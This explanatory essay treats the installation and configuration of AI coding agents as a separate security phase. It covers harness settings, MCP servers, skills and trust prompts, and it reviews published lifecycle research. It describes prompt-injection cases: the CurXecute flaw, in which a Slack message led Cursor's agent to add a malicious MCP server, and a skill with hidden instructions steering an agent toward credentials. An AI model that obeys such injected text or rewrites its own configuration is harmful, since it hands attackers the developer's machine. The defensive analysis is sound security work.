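# Installation and configuration as a separate security risk phase for AI agents

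## What is set up when an AI agent is installed

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Before it can work, someone has to download the software, sign in, connect the agent to other services, and decide what it may do without asking. They may also add extra abilities. Most of these choices are saved as files on a disk or as stored secrets, which the agent's software keeps using for weeks or months. The agent's security therefore depends on this setup phase as well as on what happens while the agent works.

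### The parts and how they fit together

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) takes its working definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is a program that the model can call with set arguments, for instance to write a file, search the web or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The loop starts when a program combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a description of each available tool into one text and sends it to the model. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the text and sends everything back. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the program reaches its step limit.

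The harness is the program that runs the loop. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex CLI, from OpenAI, are harnesses for writing software. The harness usually runs on the developer's computer, under the developer's user account. The model runs on the provider's servers and can affect the computer only through tool calls that the harness carries out, so the harness has to enforce permissions. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, written instructions change what the model tries to do, but only the harness's rules change what it can do.

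Most people add tools beyond those that come with the harness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024, lets any compatible harness use tools that other people wrote. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. It can also supply data and reusable prompt templates, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Despite the name, some MCP servers are ordinary programs that the harness starts on the developer's laptop. Others run on a company's machines and are reached at a web address.

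A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. It might explain how a team formats its release notes. Pirch and colleagues point out that a skill describes how to reach a goal rather than fixing a sequence of actions. The model picks the tools as it works, so the same skill can produce different tool calls from one run to the next.

A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session or just before a tool call, so the model doesn't choose whether to run it. In Claude Code, a hook that runs before a tool call can block the call, make Claude Code ask the user first, or let the call through without asking.

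Plugins are installable packages that may bundle skills, hooks and MCP servers. According to Anthropic, Claude Code automatically starts a plugin's MCP servers when a developer enables the plugin.

The last part of the setup is project configuration, the settings stored in a code repository (the folder where a team keeps a program's source code and its history). The harness reads these settings when someone opens the project. They can include permission rules, hooks, plugins and a list of MCP servers, and everyone who copies the repository gets them.

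Most of this is stored in two places on a computer's disk. According to Anthropic's *Explore the .claude directory*, Claude Code reads settings, hooks, skills, standing instructions and its own saved memory, among other things, from folders named `.claude`. One is in the developer's home directory and applies to every project, and each project may contain another. As the agent works, it also saves transcripts, prompt history and logs in the `.claude` folder in the home directory.

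### One installation, step by step

Suppose a developer installs Claude Code and connects it to Linear, which a team uses to track bugs and tasks. The developer then adds a skill and opens a project cloned from a colleague's repository. The harness shows a trust prompt, a request for the developer's approval before it accepts the folder.

Two of the steps use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without holding the password. The user signs in on the service's own web page, and the service issues the program a token that gives it access. The file locations in the table come from Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* and *Authentication*.

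| Step | Written to disk | Access gained | Credential | Who decided | Who asked, if anyone |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1. Install the harness | The program itself, but no settings file | Potentially, whatever the developer's user account can reach | None yet | The developer | Nobody, beyond the installer |
| 2. Sign in | A login token or key: in the Keychain on a Mac, in a file under `~/.claude` on Linux and Windows | Use of the model on the developer's account | OAuth token or API key | The developer, within any limits an administrator has set | The sign-in page |
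| 3. Connect the Linear MCP server | The server's address, in `~/.claude.json`, and a stored token | The team's tickets, to read and to act on | OAuth token from Linear | The developer | Linear's sign-in page |
| 4. Add a skill | A folder of instructions and perhaps scripts | No new permission, but new instructions for using the access that exists | None of its own | The developer, relying on the skill's author | Nobody, if the developer copies the folder by hand |
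| 5. Open the cloned project | Project configuration, which came with the clone | Very little yet; rules that restrict the agent apply at once | None new | The project's maintainers wrote the settings | Nobody yet |
| 6. Accept the trust prompt | The trust decision, in `~/.claude.json` | The project's allow rules, extra folders and most of its environment variables take effect | None new | The developer, about settings that others wrote | The harness |

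Connectors are MCP servers attached to an account on Anthropic's website. When a developer signs in to Claude Code with the same account, any connectors they previously added load automatically. The coding agent may therefore have access to a calendar that the developer connected through the website months ago.

The third step includes a choice of scope that is easy to miss. By default, Claude Code registers a new MCP server for one person in one project. Other options for the same command make the server active in all of that person's projects or add it to `.mcp.json`, a file in the repository. Once the developer commits that file, colleagues who clone the repository see a prompt to approve the server, and it connects for them too if they approve. This prompt is separate from the one asking whether they trust the folder.

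On a Mac, Claude Code normally stores its login in the Keychain, the system's encrypted store. On Linux, it stores the login in a file that only the user's account can read. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* reports that in version 2.1.257 on Linux, the same file also held the tokens for remote MCP servers, unencrypted. SecretSpec is a secrets-management tool, so its makers have an interest in the subject, but the finding is consistent with Anthropic's description of the file.

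The developer in this example never chose how often the agent should ask for permission, because the harness starts with a default set by Anthropic. In the terminal, Claude Code starts in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. The alternative is manual mode, in which the harness starts with read-only permissions and asks before it edits a file or runs most commands. Either the developer or an administrator can change the default.

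### What the harness reads again

Almost all of this happens again each time Claude Code starts. It reads its settings files, uses the stored login, connects the approved MCP servers in `.mcp.json` and makes the servers of enabled plugins available. It also looks up the saved trust decision, so a developer who has accepted a project does not see the trust prompt again. Trust covers the whole repository, except for any other repository nested inside it. If a session starts directly in the home directory, however, Claude Code keeps the decision for that session only and shows the prompt again next time.

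Answers given during work can also become settings. When Claude Code asks whether it may run a shell command and the developer picks "Yes, and don't ask again", the harness saves the approval as a rule in a local settings file. By Anthropic's account, the rule then normally applies to later sessions anywhere in that repository. Permission to edit files lapses when the session ends, though granting it feels much the same to the developer.

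According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits to a running session without a restart, including edits to permissions and hooks. Changes to `.mcp.json` take effect at the next start. Settings passed on the command line apply to one session and do not change the files.

### User, project and organization settings

Claude Code and Codex CLI separate settings by whom they affect. A user-level file covers all of one person's projects on that machine. Project-level files sit in the repository, so in practice anyone who can change the repository can change them. Organization-level settings come from an administrator, who may deliver them through device-management software.

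| Level | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
| :- | :- | :- |
| User | `~/.claude/settings.json` | `~/.codex/config.toml` |
| Project | `.claude/settings.json`, shared with the team; `.claude/settings.local.json`, personal | `.codex/config.toml` |
| Organization | `managed-settings.json`, a device policy or Anthropic's web console | `requirements.toml` and managed defaults |

When settings at different levels conflict, Claude Code gives priority to the organization's settings, with a few exceptions for stricter security values. The command line comes next, followed by the personal project file, the shared project file and the user's general settings. This order may surprise people because a file that arrives with somebody else's code overrides the preferences a developer set for every project, but it makes sense for teams that want a project to behave the same way for everyone.

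Claude Code merges the permission rules from all levels instead of choosing one level's list. It checks rules that deny an action first, then rules that ask for approval, then rules that allow it. A denial in the developer's own file therefore still holds even if the project file allows the same action. However, once the developer has trusted the folder, a project can also add permissions that the developer never wrote.

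Anthropic also prevents projects from changing some settings. For example, since version 2.1.257, a project file cannot switch Claude Code into the mode that skips permission prompts. Developers on older releases therefore have weaker protection than the current documentation describes.

Codex loads project-level files only when the user trusts the project, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. If the project is untrusted, Codex skips all of its configuration, hooks and rules but still loads the user's and the system's settings, as described in OpenAI's *Config basics*. Claude Code applies a project's restrictions immediately but applies its allow rules only once the user trusts the project. The Codex approach is easier to reason about, while Claude Code's lets a team's prohibitions take effect before anyone has answered a prompt.

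For organizations, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements from managed defaults. Users cannot override requirements. If a user's setting conflicts with one, Codex falls back to a compatible value and notifies the user. Managed defaults are starting values that users can change during a session, but Codex restores them the next time it starts. Administrators can also list the permitted MCP servers, and Codex then enables a server only if its name and identity both match an entry.

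### Personal agents and business agents

A coding agent mostly works while its user is at the keyboard. Other agents run all the time on a computer the user controls and wait for a chat message, a signal from another service or a scheduled time. OpenClaw, released in November 2025, is the best-known example. Setting up such an agent therefore includes deciding who may talk to it, which is rarely necessary for a coding agent. Pirch and colleagues describe a gateway that filters incoming messages, for example by a list of permitted accounts or a pairing procedure.

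The first step after installation is called hatching. The agent asks its owner prepared questions about its name, its style and how to address the owner, and stores the answers in text files. These files guide the model but do not enforce any rules, even when they contain security advice.

The agent's access is usually broader as well. An OpenClaw-style agent needs a key for the model, credentials for the user's accounts, access to local files, and third-party plugins, and it may work across email, calendars and web services. It can also install more skills or modify its own code, so its setup may keep changing long after the owner has finished configuring it.

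A business agent works through company accounts, and an administrator, rather than the person who gives it tasks, does much of the setup. In Anthropic's hosted coding sessions, for example, each session runs on a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer) with a fresh copy of the repository, instead of on the developer's laptop. The developer's user-level settings do not carry over to that machine, but the organization's policies can if the administrator delivers them through Anthropic's servers. Those servers also store the encrypted credential for GitHub, the service that hosts the code. The virtual machine holds only a short-lived substitute, and a proxy between the machine and GitHub attaches the real credential to each request.

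## What makes installation and configuration a separate phase

During setup, someone obtains, installs and configures an agent or an add-on, gives it credentials and approves it. During operation, the installed agent carries out tasks. An event belongs to setup if it changes the software, settings, credentials or approvals that later sessions will use, whoever or whatever caused it. This test works better than timing because the two phases can overlap, as when a developer connects a new MCP server halfway through fixing a bug.

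By this test, a developer who picks "don't ask again" for a shell command in Claude Code is doing setup in the middle of a task, because the saved rule outlasts the session. Permission to edit files ends with the session, so granting it is part of operation.

An update installs a new version of software that someone has already accepted. It repeats two parts of setup, obtaining and installing the software, but usually skips the part where a person decides whether to accept it. The new version also normally takes over the old one's credentials and permissions, whereas a newly installed program has no access until someone grants it.

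### How published work divides the lifecycle

Researchers divide the phases differently, mostly because they track different things over time. Hou and colleagues track an MCP server from the moment its developer starts to write it. *MCIP* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracks the exchange between a server and the MCP client, the part of the harness that communicates with it. *AGENTWARD* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tracks a single running agent. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 50 papers, most of them on agent security, by the stages of a software project. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate browsers, desktops and phones. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares four protocols that connect agents to tools or to each other.

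| Work | Phases | Where installation and configuration fall | Where later changes fall |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Hou and colleagues | Creation, deployment, operation, maintenance | Deployment | Maintenance |
| Jing and colleagues | Configuration, interaction, termination | Configuration | Termination |
| Zhang and colleagues | Initialization, input, memory, decision, execution | Initialization | Initialization again |
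| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Specification, design, implementation, testing, deployment, operations | Deployment | Deployment and operations |
| Chen, Liu and colleagues | Creation, deployment, operation, maintenance | Deployment | Maintenance |
| Anbiaee and colleagues | Creation and configuration, operation, update and maintenance | Creation and configuration | Update and maintenance |

"Creation" is the word most likely to mislead here, because Hou and colleagues use it for the developer's work of writing a server and declaring what it can do, while Anbiaee and colleagues use it for the point at which an agent or tool joins a system. The first version of Hou and colleagues' paper had only creation, operation and update, and *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) sorts threats under the same three names. The current version of Hou and colleagues' paper adds deployment, which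 covers the developer's release of the server, the user's installation of it, the choice of credentials and network permissions, and the registration of its tools with the harness. Setup includes the user's part of deployment and the configuration changes that Hou and colleagues place under maintenance.

Jing and colleagues treat configuration as a separate phase because defenders look for its risks by auditing configuration files, whereas they look for attacks in the interaction phase by reading logs. Configuration risks include a fake installer, a hidden backdoor and a server whose name overlaps with a trusted one. The termination phase covers what remains afterwards, such as unrevoked privileges and outdated servers.

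Zhang and colleagues use "initialization" to mean each time the agent loads its configuration, plugins and skills. Someone may install a plugin once and then start the agent hundreds of times, so setup decisions take effect at initialization, which can be long after they were made. Zhang and colleagues also want checks whenever a skill is added, changed or upgraded. Those are setup events in the stricter sense.

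Chen, Wang and colleagues give the most direct reason for separating deployment from operations. A user may install a skill once, but it keeps running across many sessions while permissions and policies change. Researchers who merge the two phases miss failures that appear only after rollout, such as a permission that no one can withdraw. Some work omits the earlier stage. *MCPShield* (2026), for example, describes a three-phase lifecycle for tool calls that begins when the client obtains a tool's description from a server it is already connected to, so it does not cover the decision to connect.

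That omission is common. Of the 50 papers that Chen, Wang and colleagues reviewed, 7 address deployment, 19 address testing and 20 address operations, though most of those 20 mention operations only in passing. Of the twelve defense systems they compared, eleven control tool calls as the agent makes them, and only one deals at all with the software's provenance (where it came from and who has handled it). These figures measure researchers' attention rather than risk, but they do mean that the evidence about setup is thinner than the evidence about prompt injection.

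### A risk rating of the stages

Anbiaee and colleagues, from the University of New Brunswick and Mastercard, conclude that creation and configuration is the lifecycle phase with the most impact. They compared MCP with Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), three protocols that mainly connect agents with other agents. Their method follows a risk-assessment guide from NIST, the US standards institute.

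The paper lists twelve weaknesses, four for each stage. The four at creation and configuration are weak identity checks, no protection against tampering with registration files, names that can collide, and no basic security policy for newcomers. For each protocol, it assesses how likely an attacker is to exploit a weakness and how much damage would follow. Likelihood depends on whether the protocol requires a safeguard, makes it optional or lacks it, and on how exposed a typical deployment is. Impact depends on the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability and on how far the damage spreads.

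Both judgments use a scale of low (1), medium (2) and high (3), and the risk is their product:

R = L × I

A score of 1 or 2 counts as low risk, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high. A weakness with medium likelihood and high impact scores 6, so it is high risk. At the creation and configuration stage, MCP and Agora rate worst because almost anyone can register a component under almost any name. A2A rates better because it authenticates with scoped tokens. ANP rates best because it ties each identity to a cryptographic identifier, but none of the four is low risk on every weakness.

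A rating like this is useful for comparing designs because it applies the same criteria to all four protocols and identifies safeguards that a protocol leaves optional. It cannot show how often attacks happen. The paper reports using no incident data because the protocols are too new to have much. The rating also describes protocols rather than products. For example, MCP doesn't require a trust prompt, but a harness may show one anyway.

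The ranking of the stages is less well supported than the ranking of the protocols. It depends on which four weaknesses were chosen for each stage, and the formula scores each weakness separately, so it does not account for how a flaw at one stage makes a later stage worse. The paper puts creation and configuration first on the grounds that early weaknesses spread and become hard to fix, which is plausible, but multiplying likelihood by impact does not establish it. The paper also calls update and maintenance "the most crucial stage", which is hard to reconcile with ranking creation and configuration first.

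Jing and colleagues call the interaction between client and server the most vulnerable part of MCP. The two views are compatible if interaction is easiest to attack and configuration is where mistakes do the most harm, but neither group measured the difference. The benchmark in *MCIP*, with 2,218 synthetic examples, covers only the interaction phase.

In their one experiment, Anbiaee and colleagues connected a client to two MCP servers, one legitimate and one hostile, that offered a payment tool under the same name. When the client took the first match, it called the hostile server in all 100 trials if that server was listed first, and in none if it was listed second. When the two tools had identical descriptions and the client chose at random, it called the hostile server in 52 of 100 trials. They propose binding each tool's identity cryptographically to its provider. They classify the flaw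 as an operation-stage weakness. The wrong call does happen during operation, but it is possible only because someone had already connected the hostile server.

### The argument for a separate phase

The argument for a separate phase starts from the claim that setup determines what an agent may do and whom it trusts. Chen, Liu and colleagues observe that the same model's risks change once someone gives it tools, sessions and permissions. A mistake that would produce a wrong sentence in a chat window can then delete a file. Zhang and colleagues add that every later stage inherits the components, permissions and default assumptions that the agent accepted at initialization.

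A software engineer could fairly object that much of this is ordinary supply-chain security under a new name. Installing any program means trusting its author and giving it access, and the field already has signatures, records of how a package was built, and pinning. Chen, Wang and colleagues write that MCP turns tool integration into a supply-chain problem, and they complain that agent developers have been slow to adopt existing methods.

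Those methods establish where a package came from and whether anyone has altered it, but not which accounts the agent may use or which actions it may take without asking. A developer can install a genuine, unaltered MCP server and still give it a token that covers far more than the task needs. A signature on a skill also can't certify what the model will do, because the model decides how to carry out the skill's instructions. Supply-chain security therefore covers obtaining software during setup, but leaves out most of what is involved in granting access.

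Another argument for a separate phase is that people make these decisions before most protections are running and when they have the least evidence. A control that reviews tool calls has nothing to review until the agent makes one, and the installer runs outside the harness. Anbiaee and colleagues similarly argue that protocol safeguards that depend on an identity cannot work until something has established that identity.

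Setup is arguably easier to defend than operation. The files don't change during setup and nobody is waiting for an answer, so a scanner can spend several minutes on a skill, while a control during operation may have to judge an action in a moment. Some protections also work from the start. For example, Codex CLI ignores a project's configuration unless the user has trusted the project.

Setup is the best time to inspect software, but the inspector sees only descriptions and code, not behavior. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this limit with a user who installs a skill. Its description is harmless, but it contains obfuscated instructions that steer the agent toward credentials. Their scanner detects that the contents don't match the description, but the evidence may be too weak to justify blocking the skill, so the system attaches a warning and lets it load. Later, during a harmless programming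 task, the agent plans to read a sensitive file. The plan clearly doesn't fit the task, so the system blocks the action. Zhang and colleagues built this case to illustrate their design and report no success rates, so it shows that such a sequence can happen, but not how often. It does suggest a narrower version of the claim, that setup is the phase with the least evidence of behavior.

Setup decisions also last, because the harness reuses saved approvals and logins. Someone who accepts a project once has in effect accepted it for every later session, including sessions in which the agent handles more sensitive work than anyone expected at the time.

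Installation and configuration have no clear end, because people keep adding skills and servers, and the harness reloads its settings at every start. Setup is a series of episodes scattered through the life of an agent, so "continuous configuration" might be a more accurate term than "phase". Setup is still distinct from ordinary work because each episode differs in what it leaves behind. But an administrator can't check an agent on its first day and be done. Zhang and colleagues reject one-time screening for the same reason, and they want the results of an early check to follow a skill into later stages.

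These claims imply that protection during operation cannot replace protection at setup. The most serious objection comes from containment. If every tool call ran in a sandbox (an environment that restricts which files and networks a program can reach) with only the access the task required, installing a malicious skill would do little harm. The demonstration by Zhang and colleagues supports this objection, because the check at initialization let the skill through and control at the point of action prevented the harm.

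Containment reduces the damage from a bad installation, possibly by a great deal, but it has two limits. First, someone has to decide what the sandbox may access, and that decision is itself part of setup. Second, an agent that handles email needs access to the mailbox, so a malicious add-on may be able to misuse it without exceeding its permissions. How much damage containment would prevent is an open question. Of the twelve defense systems that Chen, Wang and colleagues compared, two deal with runtime containment, and none of the ten benchmarks they reviewed tests what happens when someone revokes a permission or tries to recover from a compromise.

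Protecting setup is also not enough on its own, because a well-chosen, correctly configured agent can still read a hostile web page. The argument supports protecting both periods, but it doesn't show that setup deserves more of the effort.

### Hard cases

When a problem straddles two stages, Chen, Liu and colleagues assign it to the earliest stage at which it entered the system or at which someone could still have constrained it. This rule helps separate where a failure became possible from where it became visible. Applied strictly, however, it would assign nearly every problem to setup, since giving the agent less access would have limited almost any failure. They describe their framework as a heuristic, and it works best when one also asks what an event changed.

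Cloning a repository does not change the agent. If a developer then opens the repository in a harness and accepts the trust prompt, the project's permission rules and other settings take effect for later sessions. Accepting the prompt is therefore a setup event, even though it feels like starting work. The same repository may also contain a text file with hostile instructions. If the agent reads and obeys that file during a task, the attack is a prompt injection during operation. Declining the trust prompt keeps the project's permission rules from taking effect, but it does not stop an agent that reads the text file from obeying it.

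An automatic update installs new software without a new decision. It counts as setup by the test of what changes, because later sessions will run different code. The last decision was to turn automatic updates on or leave the default in place, perhaps a year earlier. Pinning the version would restore the decision, but users would then have to notice security fixes themselves, and Anbiaee and colleagues count the continued use of old, vulnerable versions as a threat in its own right. They also say that MCP does not force a server to obtain new credentials after an update, so the new version can inherit tokens issued for the old one.

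A remote MCP server that changes its behavior fits the definition least well. Its operator can replace the code at any time while the address, token and approval on the user's machine stay the same, so a search for setup events would find none. Anbiaee and colleagues call the deliberate form of this a "rug pull", in which a tool behaves properly until people depend on it and then turns harmful. Under the rule from Chen, Liu and colleagues, the case could belong to deployment, because the user accepted a server that nobody could pin to a fixed version, or to maintenance, because something outside the local setup changed. It is more useful to date the exposure from setup and the attack from operation. A user who connects a remote server is trusting its present code and its operator's future conduct, and an inspection on the day of connection can't check the operator's future conduct.

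The last case is a real vulnerability in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The security firm Aim Security found it and named it CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135). According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136*, Aim Security reported the flaw to Cursor on July 7, 2025 and published its findings on August 1, and attackers had not used the flaw before then. Aim Security and Tenable both sell security products, but the official record supports the main points.

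That record, NIST's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail*, attributes the vulnerability to an inconsistent approval rule. Cursor's agent could write files in the open project without approval, except when editing existing files whose names begin with a dot, which often hold settings. Creating a new file of this kind required no approval, so if a project had no file listing its MCP servers, the agent could create one without asking. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent do so. In Tenable's example, the attacker's instructions arrive in a Slack message, which the agent reads through an MCP server that the developer has connected. The agent then changes the list of MCP servers, and Cursor runs the program named in the new entry before the developer can reject the edit.

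The effect was serious because, as Abu (2025) notes in summarizing Aim's findings, Cursor runs with the developer's privileges. NIST describes a file being created inside the project, whereas Tenable and Abu describe changes to the user's global settings. Abu gives version 1.3 as the fix, but NIST lists every version below 1.3.9 as affected and Tenable names 1.3.9 as the fixed version, so 1.3.9 is safer to rely on.

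The whole attack took place during operation, but it had the effect of a setup step that nobody had decided on. The agent read a message and wrote a file that added an MCP server, which is what a developer does when connecting Linear. Cursor treated the entry as if the developer had chosen it. Cursor's advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, describes the route to code execution as the addition of a new MCP server.

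An inspection at installation would probably have found nothing wrong, because neither the Slack server nor the developer's settings had to be malicious. The weakness was in how Cursor protected those settings afterwards. A harness therefore has to guard its configuration against the agent it runs for as long as the agent can write files. Cursor has to ask for approval before the agent creates or edits a settings file, and wait for the answer before starting any server the file lists.

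## Whether the installed software is the software the user wanted

Every later setup decision depends on having the right program. If a user installs a counterfeit copy of Claude Code, it may not enforce the restrictions they set. An installation is authentic if its files are the ones the intended developer released. An authentic installation can still be unsafe, because a developer can release harmful software.

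Authenticity can fail in three ways. The user can get the software from a false source, one unconnected to the developer, such as a copied download page. A misleading name can lead the user to pick someone else's software from a genuine store. Or the distribution channel can be compromised, so that the user picks the right item in the right place but gets files that an attacker has substituted.

Hou and colleagues define installer spoofing as distributing altered installers that add malicious code or a backdoor during the installation of an MCP server. They link it to unofficial one-step installers, which people use because configuring servers by hand is awkward. They define name collision as registering a server under a name identical or confusingly similar to that of a legitimate one, so that users install the wrong server.

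Name collision is one kind of misleading name. Installer spoofing is broader than a false source, because an altered installer can come from a fake page or from a genuine store that an attacker has broken into. Users can learn to avoid fake pages, but they have little chance of noticing an altered file in their usual store.

### Fake installers for Claude Code and Codex

In March 2026, Push Security reported copies of Claude Code's installation page that reached people through Google Ads shown above the results for searches such as "Claude Code install". Cohen (2026), of the security firm Pillar, describes near-perfect copies in which the attackers had replaced the installation command with their own. Running that command installed Amatera Stealer, an infostealer (malware that collects secrets from a computer and sends them to its operator). According to Briefly's *Fake installation pages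 Claude Code spreads infostealer*, Amatera takes browser data, cookies, session tokens and system information. A session token can let its holder use an account without the password.

Some of the fake pages then sent the visitor to the genuine site. Anyone who finished the installation there would have had a genuine copy of Claude Code on an infected machine, and probably no reason to suspect anything.

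On March 31, Anthropic exposed Claude Code's source code through a packaging error. Trend Micro found that within 24 hours, attackers who had been distributing fake AI tools since at least February were offering "leaked" copies of Claude Code that delivered infostealers. Advice to use the official site would not have helped these victims much, because they were looking for something the site did not offer.

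In May, ads for the Claude app led Mac users to shared chats on Claude.ai itself, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Abuse Google Ads and Claude.ai Chat Feature to Trick macOS Users* (2026). Claude.ai lets users share a conversation as a web page, and the attackers used such pages to trick readers into installing an infostealer. Checking the domain would not have exposed the attack, because a domain identifies who runs a website but not necessarily who wrote the page.

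In August, Cato Networks (2026) reported a similar campaign against people looking for Codex. A sponsored search result above OpenAI's own led to a page on Google Sites, a free service for building websites. Techzine's *Fake Codex download page on Google Sites spreads AMOS infostealer* adds that the page offered versions for macOS and Linux, though Cato saw it deliver malware, the infostealer Atomic macOS Stealer, only on macOS. *Warning for Mac users*, a notice from Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team, describes ads for a fake Claude Code that installed another infostealer, MacSync, to steal credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

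Push Security, Pillar, Trend Micro and Cato all sell security products, and Cato mentions in its report that its customers already had protection. Their accounts agree closely on the method, so it is fairly safe to believe the campaigns took place. The campaigns' reach is much less certain, because an ad shows whom the attackers targeted but not how many people ran the command.

### Misleading names in extension registries

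Cursor and several other editors with built-in agents are modified versions of Microsoft's VS Code, but they take their extensions from Open VSX, a separate public registry. According to Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk*, these editors had inherited Microsoft's list of recommended extensions, and some extensions on the list did not exist on Open VSX. Anyone could have claimed the unused names. The editor would then have recommended a stranger's extension to every developer who had, for example, the PostgreSQL database installed.

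Koi, a security firm, uploaded a harmless placeholder under the PostgreSQL extension's name. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* reports that more than 500 people installed it, and that Cursor and Google have since fixed the problem. Koi's test showed that developers will install an extension their editor recommends without checking who published it.

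In 2025, a developer who used Cursor installed a fake extension for Solidity, a programming language for cryptocurrency contracts, and had about $500,000 stolen. The extension had been downloaded more than 50,000 times from Open VSX before its removal on July 2, but Snyk, drawing on research by Kaspersky, knew of no other victim. Download counts are therefore a poor measure of harm, and they can also mislead users, who may take a high number as a sign that an extension is genuine.

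### The altered Claude Code extension

On October 29, 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace served altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) is an early analysis published for Phorion, which sells software for monitoring company computers. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, without any click from the user, and had the permissions of the editor and its user.

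Cursor's *Security notice* of the same day gives the window as 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and puts the number of affected users at no more than 5,000. At first it named only version 2.1.313. Cursor clarified the affected versions the next day, and the updated Japanese notice, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, lists the Windows and macOS builds of both 2.1.312 and 2.1.313. A developer who checked on the first day and found 2.1.312 could have wrongly concluded that the machine was safe.

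The extension collected details about the computer and its user, sent them to the attacker and tried to set up lasting remote access. Cursor says that on most machines the attacker could not have logged in, because that step needed administrator rights and the malicious code contained errors. Hall also found an error, but warns that the error would not have protected a Mac whose owner had already turned on remote login. Cursor also told users that uninstalling the extension might not be enough.

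Some early commentary blamed Anthropic. Heaton (2026) recounts in *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor* that Anthropic denied it had been hacked. Microsoft confirmed that the altered versions never appeared on its marketplace or on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) likewise cites an Anthropic staff member who said the versions on the company's official channels were fine.

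Cursor explained the cause on November 13 in *An update on our recent security incident*. The attacker had obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, an outside company that trained and ran models for Cursor. The key gave access to old records of coding-agent sessions, and a small number of those records contained credentials. The attacker used these credentials to get into some of Cursor's internal tools and found more credentials. One of the stolen credentials let the attacker place the altered copies directly in the cache from which the marketplace serves extensions.

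Cursor's marketplace gets its extensions from Open VSX, which never held the altered files. The attacker therefore did not need access to Anthropic's publishing account to replace its software, and anyone who inspected the Open VSX listing that day would have found nothing wrong. This account comes from Cursor, whose systems failed, but it reflects poorly on the company and is consistent with what Microsoft and Anthropic said. Cursor has since replaced its credentials, checked its other extensions and rebuilt the marketplace.

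### The Cline release that installed a second agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On February 17, 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of its command-line package on npm, according to the maintainers' advisory quoted in The Hacker News (2026). The only change was an extra installation step that installed the personal agent OpenClaw.

According to the advisory in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, the attack window lasted about eight hours. The maintainers then published a clean version, 2.4.0, marked 2.3.0 as a version to avoid, and revoked the token. The attack did not affect Cline's code editor extensions.

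The package had more than 4,000 downloads, according to *Supply Chain Attack Secretly Installs OpenClaw for Cline Users* (2026). Automated build systems and security scanners also download packages, so this figure is not a count of computers with an unwanted agent. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* quotes Microsoft's threat researchers, who saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

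The token came from an automated process in which an AI model sorted incoming bug reports. isotope13's *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw* reports that Cline had removed this process because it was vulnerable, but had not revoked the token. A weakness in an agent's operation therefore became a setup problem for everyone who installed the next release. It is unclear who published that release. A researcher, Khan, had written about the flaw, and Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* quotes him as saying he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository.

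OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but Gooding, in *Cline CLI npm Package Compromised via Suspected Cache Poisoning Attack*, points to its broad system access and its links to messaging services as possible sources of harm. (Gooding writes for Socket, which sells protection against malicious packages.) The immediate danger was probably small, because a newly installed OpenClaw has no credentials yet, but the attacker could have used the same token to deliver far more harmful software.

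### Ordinary malware or an agent risk

Fake installers arguably have little to do with agents. Amatera and Atomic macOS Stealer would take the same data if the ad had offered a PDF reader. The attack needs no language model, and the victim may never get an agent. Trend Micro's timeline also suggests that the operators moved to whichever brand was in the news.

Agents make the deception easier, partly because of how people install them. Claude Code's genuine installation page gives the user a command to paste into a terminal, so a fake page that does the same looks normal. Cohen notes that the March ads also targeted non-technical "vibe coders", who build software by describing it to a model. Many of them presumably can't tell a suspicious command from an ordinary one.

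Victims also expect to grant an agent broad access. Someone who is about to let a program read files, run commands and sign in to accounts may not be alarmed when its installer asks for a password, although the same request from a PDF reader would look odd. This is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing how often people fall for fake agents with how often they fall for other fake software.

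An installed agent may also give an attacker more to steal. According to the website vibecodehq, a malicious version of Nx Console, a VS Code extension, looked for Claude Code's settings file. However, any malware running under the user's account could do this, whether or not it posed as an agent.

The same caution applies to the altered Claude Code extension. It got its access from the editor, and a backdoored color theme would have had the same access. The Cline case is the strongest example of an agent risk, because OpenClaw was not a malicious program that a malware scanner could find. The only problem was that nobody had decided to install it. The fake-installer campaigns are better classed as ordinary malware that exploits agent setup. Their number is better evidence of the popularity of Claude Code and Codex than of the security of either product.

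### What signatures, verified publishers and official channels prove

To sign a program, a developer computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the files) and uses a private key to produce a signature from it. The installer computes the hash again and checks it against the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the files since the developer signed them. A certificate can link the key to a named company.

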